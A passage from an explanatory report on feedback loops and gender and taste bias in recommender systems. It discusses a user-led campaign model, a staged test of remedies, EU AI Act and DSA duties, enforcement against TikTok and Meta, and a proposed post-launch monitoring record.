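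Their theoretical model explains when this can work. The recommender finds patterns in a table of users' ratings and discards those weaker than a threshold. If majority and minority users like completely different items, it may discard the minority's pattern and show everyone the majority's favourites.

In this invented example, 100 users rate a popular song 1, and nine others rate a niche song 1. When tastes don't overlap, a pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, so the strengths are 10 and 3. If the threshold is 4, the recommender drops the niche pattern and shows all 109 users the popular song.

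Now suppose 50 of the majority users also rate the niche song 0.9. The strength of the second pattern rises to 4.8, so the recommender keeps it. It then recommends the niche song to its nine fans and still recommends the popular one to everyone else, because they rate it higher.

If all 100 majority users joined, the strength of the second pattern would fall to 2.2. Liking the popular song and liking the niche song would then look like almost the same taste, and the system would recommend the popular song to the niche fans again. A campaign therefore needs enough participants, but their behaviour has to remain distinguishable from their ordinary tastes.

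Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the campaign gives no user a worse recommendation and gives some users a better one. The platform also benefits, whether it values accuracy or engagement, because the campaign improves recommendations and adds interactions. A protest against the algorithm may therefore give the company little reason to change it.

They also simulated a campaign for ten little-known authors, using data from the book site Goodreads and a recommender built on a language model. They assumed that 80% of the readers of popular books took part. Before the campaign, the recommender suggested an author's book to between 7% and 58% of the test users who wanted it. Afterwards, it did so for at least 90%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

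Real campaigns would rarely reach 80% of readers, and the simulation had only 10 to 26 test users for each author. The researchers also trained each model only once, so the simulation doesn't show whether the gains would last after the campaign ended. Bots can use the same method to promote anything. A campaign also makes the log a less accurate record of what people like, and users have to do the work instead of the company.

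### A test over twelve retrainings

Suppose the video service wants to test calibration to surveyed tastes combined with 1% exploration. It retrains its recommender weekly and randomly assigns users to three groups.

| Group | Feed | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Current ranking | Reactions from the control group only |
| Remedy | Calibration and exploration | Reactions from the remedy group only |
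| Holdout | Random videos on topics each user chose in a survey | None, because no model orders this feed |

The first two groups need separate models. If they shared one, the remedy group's more varied data would also shape the control group's recommendations, and the test would understate the benefit. The holdout is free of the loop because users' reactions don't affect what they see next. Keeping it small limits how many people get a feed they find less relevant. If folk fans get too little folk music even in the holdout, the catalogue probably contains too little of it, and changing the ranking won't fully close the gap.

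The company should report results separately for football fans and folk fans, and for women and men. For each group, it should measure satisfaction, the share of users who stay, and the gap between what people want and what they get. It should also measure women creators' share of attention, test each model's predictions on randomly chosen videos, and include people who have left in its surveys.

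The gap between what folk fans want and what they get starts at 25 percentage points. Suppose it grows by 2% at each retraining in the control group and shrinks by 10% in the remedy group. After one round the gaps are 25.5 and 22.5 points, a difference that a small test could miss. After 12 rounds they are about 32 and 7 points.

Before starting, the company should write down when it will stop. It might end the test early if the share of users who stay is significantly lower than in the control group for any user group. Checking 12 times at the usual 5% significance level could produce a false alarm 46% of the time if the checks were independent. To reduce this risk, the company should divide 5% by 12, which gives about 0.4% per check, and divide again by the number of user groups. It could keep the remedy if the gap after 12 rounds is less than half the control group's and no user group's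 satisfaction has fallen by more than an agreed amount. If the result is unclear, it could run 12 more rounds and then decide.

Finally, the company should switch the remedy off for a random half of the remedy group, give that half its own model and retrain four more times. If the gap starts to grow again, the remedy only works while it is in use.

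## Meeting legal duties and monitoring the system after launch

A company keeps retraining its model after a test ends, so a gap that closed during the test can open again. EU law will soon require companies to guard against this in some systems. Article 15(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops.

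This wording fits some of the five loops better than others. In a feature loop or a model loop, the system's outputs directly affect its later inputs. In a sampling loop, people whom the system serves badly leave, and a company might argue that the provision doesn't cover this.

The provision also doesn't define "continue to learn", so a company could claim that a model retrained weekly doesn't qualify because it stays fixed between updates. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for*, a newsletter article for practitioners, gives the example of a hiring tool that receives outcome data only for the candidates it recommended. That tool has a model loop whether it is updated hourly or yearly, so an assessor should treat scheduled retraining as covered until a court or regulator decides otherwise.

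### Which recommenders are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In employment, these include placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The table uses examples from the European Commission's *Employment* page.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
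|---|---|---|
| Targeted job adverts on social media | Yes | Affects who learns about a vacancy |
| Candidate ranking for recruiters | Yes | Strongly influences the shortlist, even if recruiters can override it |
| Ranking of freelancers for consumers | Yes | Affects who gets future work |
| Employment agency tool that suggests vacancies to jobseekers | Yes | Affects which jobs people see |
| Job finder that shares its results only with the candidate | No | The candidate controls it, outside the recruitment process |
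| Adverts that promote an employer but no specific job | No | Concerns no vacancy |

The fourth and fifth systems could recommend the same jobs with the same bias against women, but only the agency's tool would be high-risk.

The high-risk list does not include ordinary social media, music or film feeds. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but the final Act left them out. LinkedIn's candidate search probably counts as high-risk, but the feed in which women reported losing reach does not.

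Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk label if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests, so a system that predicts each person's clicks would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

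### The postponed dates

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

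Under the final text published by the European Union, a system already on the market before the duties start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear from the text whether retraining counts as a change of design. If retraining doesn't count, a job-advert system launched in 2026 could become steadily more biased through feedback without ever falling under Article 15(4).

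The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and political opinions. A new Article 4a lets companies process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. The article also covers systems that are not high-risk, so a video service could use it to check how well its feed serves an ethnic minority. Gender does not count as sensitive data, although ordinary data protection rules still apply to it.

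Article 4a permits these checks but does not require them. The company must first establish that other data, such as anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside assessor will therefore usually have to work with group totals.

### What large platforms must do now

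Social media feeds fall mainly under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which already applies. Its strictest duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty | Limit for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters and why they matter, in plain language | Does not require publication of exact weights |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before major changes | The platform assesses itself |
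| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Sets no numerical limit |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Auditors depend heavily on the platform's records |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Helps only users who choose it |
| 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Does not oblige the platform to run new experiments |

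Article 27 also applies to smaller platforms, except for the smallest companies. Article 34 requires platforms to consider how their recommenders and advertising systems contribute to risks including discrimination and gender-based violence. Misogynistic videos and skewed job adverts clearly fall within this duty. Recommending too much football to a folk fan probably doesn't, unless it also harms something the law protects, such as media diversity.

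A feed without profiling can still create feedback loops. A platform could comply with Article 38 by showing everyone the most popular posts. In the cycle lane example, this would put the majority's post first. Posts that became popular early would also be seen more and so become more popular, as songs did in the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues. A chronological feed avoids this ranking loop, but earlier recommendations still affect whom users follow.

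The EU's AI Act and DSA overlap when a large platform contains a high-risk system. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against the providers of such systems. It also makes the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the starting point for examining these systems, so an assessor should ask for those documents first.

### Enforcement against recommender design

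The latest action on recommender design is the European Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok broke the DSA, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Euronews reported it on 6 November 2026 in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), the Commission found fault with both TikTok's risk assessment under Article 34 and its countermeasures under Article 35.

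The Commission describes a feedback loop. According to press release extracts in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok's system treats repeated viewing of videos about weight loss or body image as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. People may watch such videos because they are distressed, so repeated viewing may be a poor measure of interest. TikTok disputes the findings, and they do not decide the case. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

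Isola also describes preliminary findings against TikTok on addictive design in February 2026 and on the protection of minors in July. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported a July finding against Instagram and Facebook that covered infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations. These cases show that the Commission is willing to challenge a recommender's design as well as individual posts. They concern compulsive use, mental health and children, so they don't establish how much exposure women's work should get or when a gender stereotype becomes a systemic risk.

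The Commission has also enforced the rules on data access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

### Equality rulings on Facebook job adverts

Equality law applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it.

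On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this test to Facebook. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Clara Wichmann Foundation brought the case with Global Witness, whose adverts had reached very unequal audiences. The Institute found that Meta's Irish company discriminated indirectly when it showed job adverts to Dutch users. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira notes that the ruling rests on Dutch equal treatment law, which draws on EU law.

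In the Institute's view, Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this. A platform therefore can't defend itself just by saying that the employer did not target by gender, because the platform chose who saw the advert.

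France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* names the complainants as Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The watchdog found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* reports that adverts for mechanics had gone almost entirely to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women. The watchdog gave Meta three months to set out corrective measures.

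Meta rejected the French decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can force the company to comply, so the rulings matter mainly because a court could adopt their legal reasoning.

Accurate predictions would not automatically be a defence. Even if women click less often on adverts for mechanic jobs, Meta would have to justify disadvantaging the women who want them. It might argue that showing relevant adverts is a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that such unequal delivery is necessary. This would be difficult if a correction could narrow the gap with few drawbacks.

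Equality bodies may find it easier to obtain evidence in future. The Omnibus clarifies that they can request AI Act documents through the authority that supervises the system, and they keep any existing powers to demand information directly from companies.

### British guidance and an American settlement

The UK relies more on voluntary action. In November 2025 its media regulator, Ofcom, published guidance under the Online Safety Act on the safety of women and girls online. It suggests that companies have their recommenders promote varied content and perspectives to counter misogynistic echo chambers. Companies don't have to adopt the guidance's good-practice steps, although the Act's duties on illegal content and child protection are binding. Ofcom plans to report in 2027 on what companies have done.

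The United States has produced a more precise standard, but for a narrower problem. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a case against Meta over discrimination in housing adverts. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advert with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 44% of the viewers, the difference is six percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference for sex to ten points or less for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered by the target.

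The settlement was due to run until June 2026. It set a number that an independent reviewer could check, which neither the AI Act nor the DSA does. But it used the eligible audience as its baseline, so it would not detect bias in an advertiser's choice of audience. It also measured only who saw an advert, not whether they later found a home.

### A monitoring record

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that monitoring helps companies deal with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, monitoring should also cover interactions with other AI systems, which could reveal hidden feedback loops. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

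The table shows an example of a more specific record that an assessor can ask for now, for a platform that shows job adverts and other content. The company would add an entry each time it retrains the system. The limits in the table are examples, not legal thresholds.

| What to log | For which groups | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date, ranking weights and sources of training data | Whole system | Any unexplained change |
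| Share of showings chosen at random, with their probabilities | Each user group and type of item | Below 1% |
| Share of viewers compared with share of the eligible audience | Women and men, for each type of job | 5 points below the launch figure, or 10 below the eligible share |
| Creators' share of attention | Women and men, within and across topics | 5 points below the launch figure |
| Predicted and actual clicks on random showings | Women and men, and users with majority and minority tastes | A 20% error for any group |
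| Gap between what users want and what they get, from the latest survey | Users with majority and minority tastes | 5 points wider than at launch |
| Share of users and creators who stay | All the groups above | Significantly below the holdout or an earlier cohort |

Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a slow feedback loop. Suppose women are 44% of the viewers of engineering job adverts at launch, and their share shrinks by 2% of its current value at each retraining. After twelve retrainings, it is 34.5%. An alarm set for a fall of two points in one retraining would never go off, because the largest fall, at the first retraining, is only 0.9 points. An alarm set at five points below the launch figure would go off at the sixth retraining.

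The record should include the number of people behind each figure. A share of 44% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 viewers, but about five points with 100. For rare types of job, the company should combine data from several retrainings instead of leaving those jobs out. It should also check combinations of groups, such as women from an ethnic minority, because acceptable averages for women and for the minority could hide a large gap for minority women.

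The company should decide in advance who acts when a monitored figure crosses its limit. One named person outside the team rewarded for engagement should have the power to block the new model. This person could have two working days, for example, to restore an earlier version, order a correction or allow the model to continue. They would record the decision, the reasons and a date for the next check. If the company overrides the decision, a board member should sign the override.

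Providers will also have to report some cases to a regulator. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in a high-risk job-advert system may qualify. The law firm CMS says providers generally have to report such incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Reports about high-risk systems on very large platforms go to the AI Office.

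The company should test its fallback before a problem occurs. Returning to an earlier model restores the old ranking, but the log still contains users' reactions to the biased ranking. If engineers retrain the earlier model on that log, the gap may come back. They should therefore mark the data collected since the problem began and reweight or exclude it before retraining.
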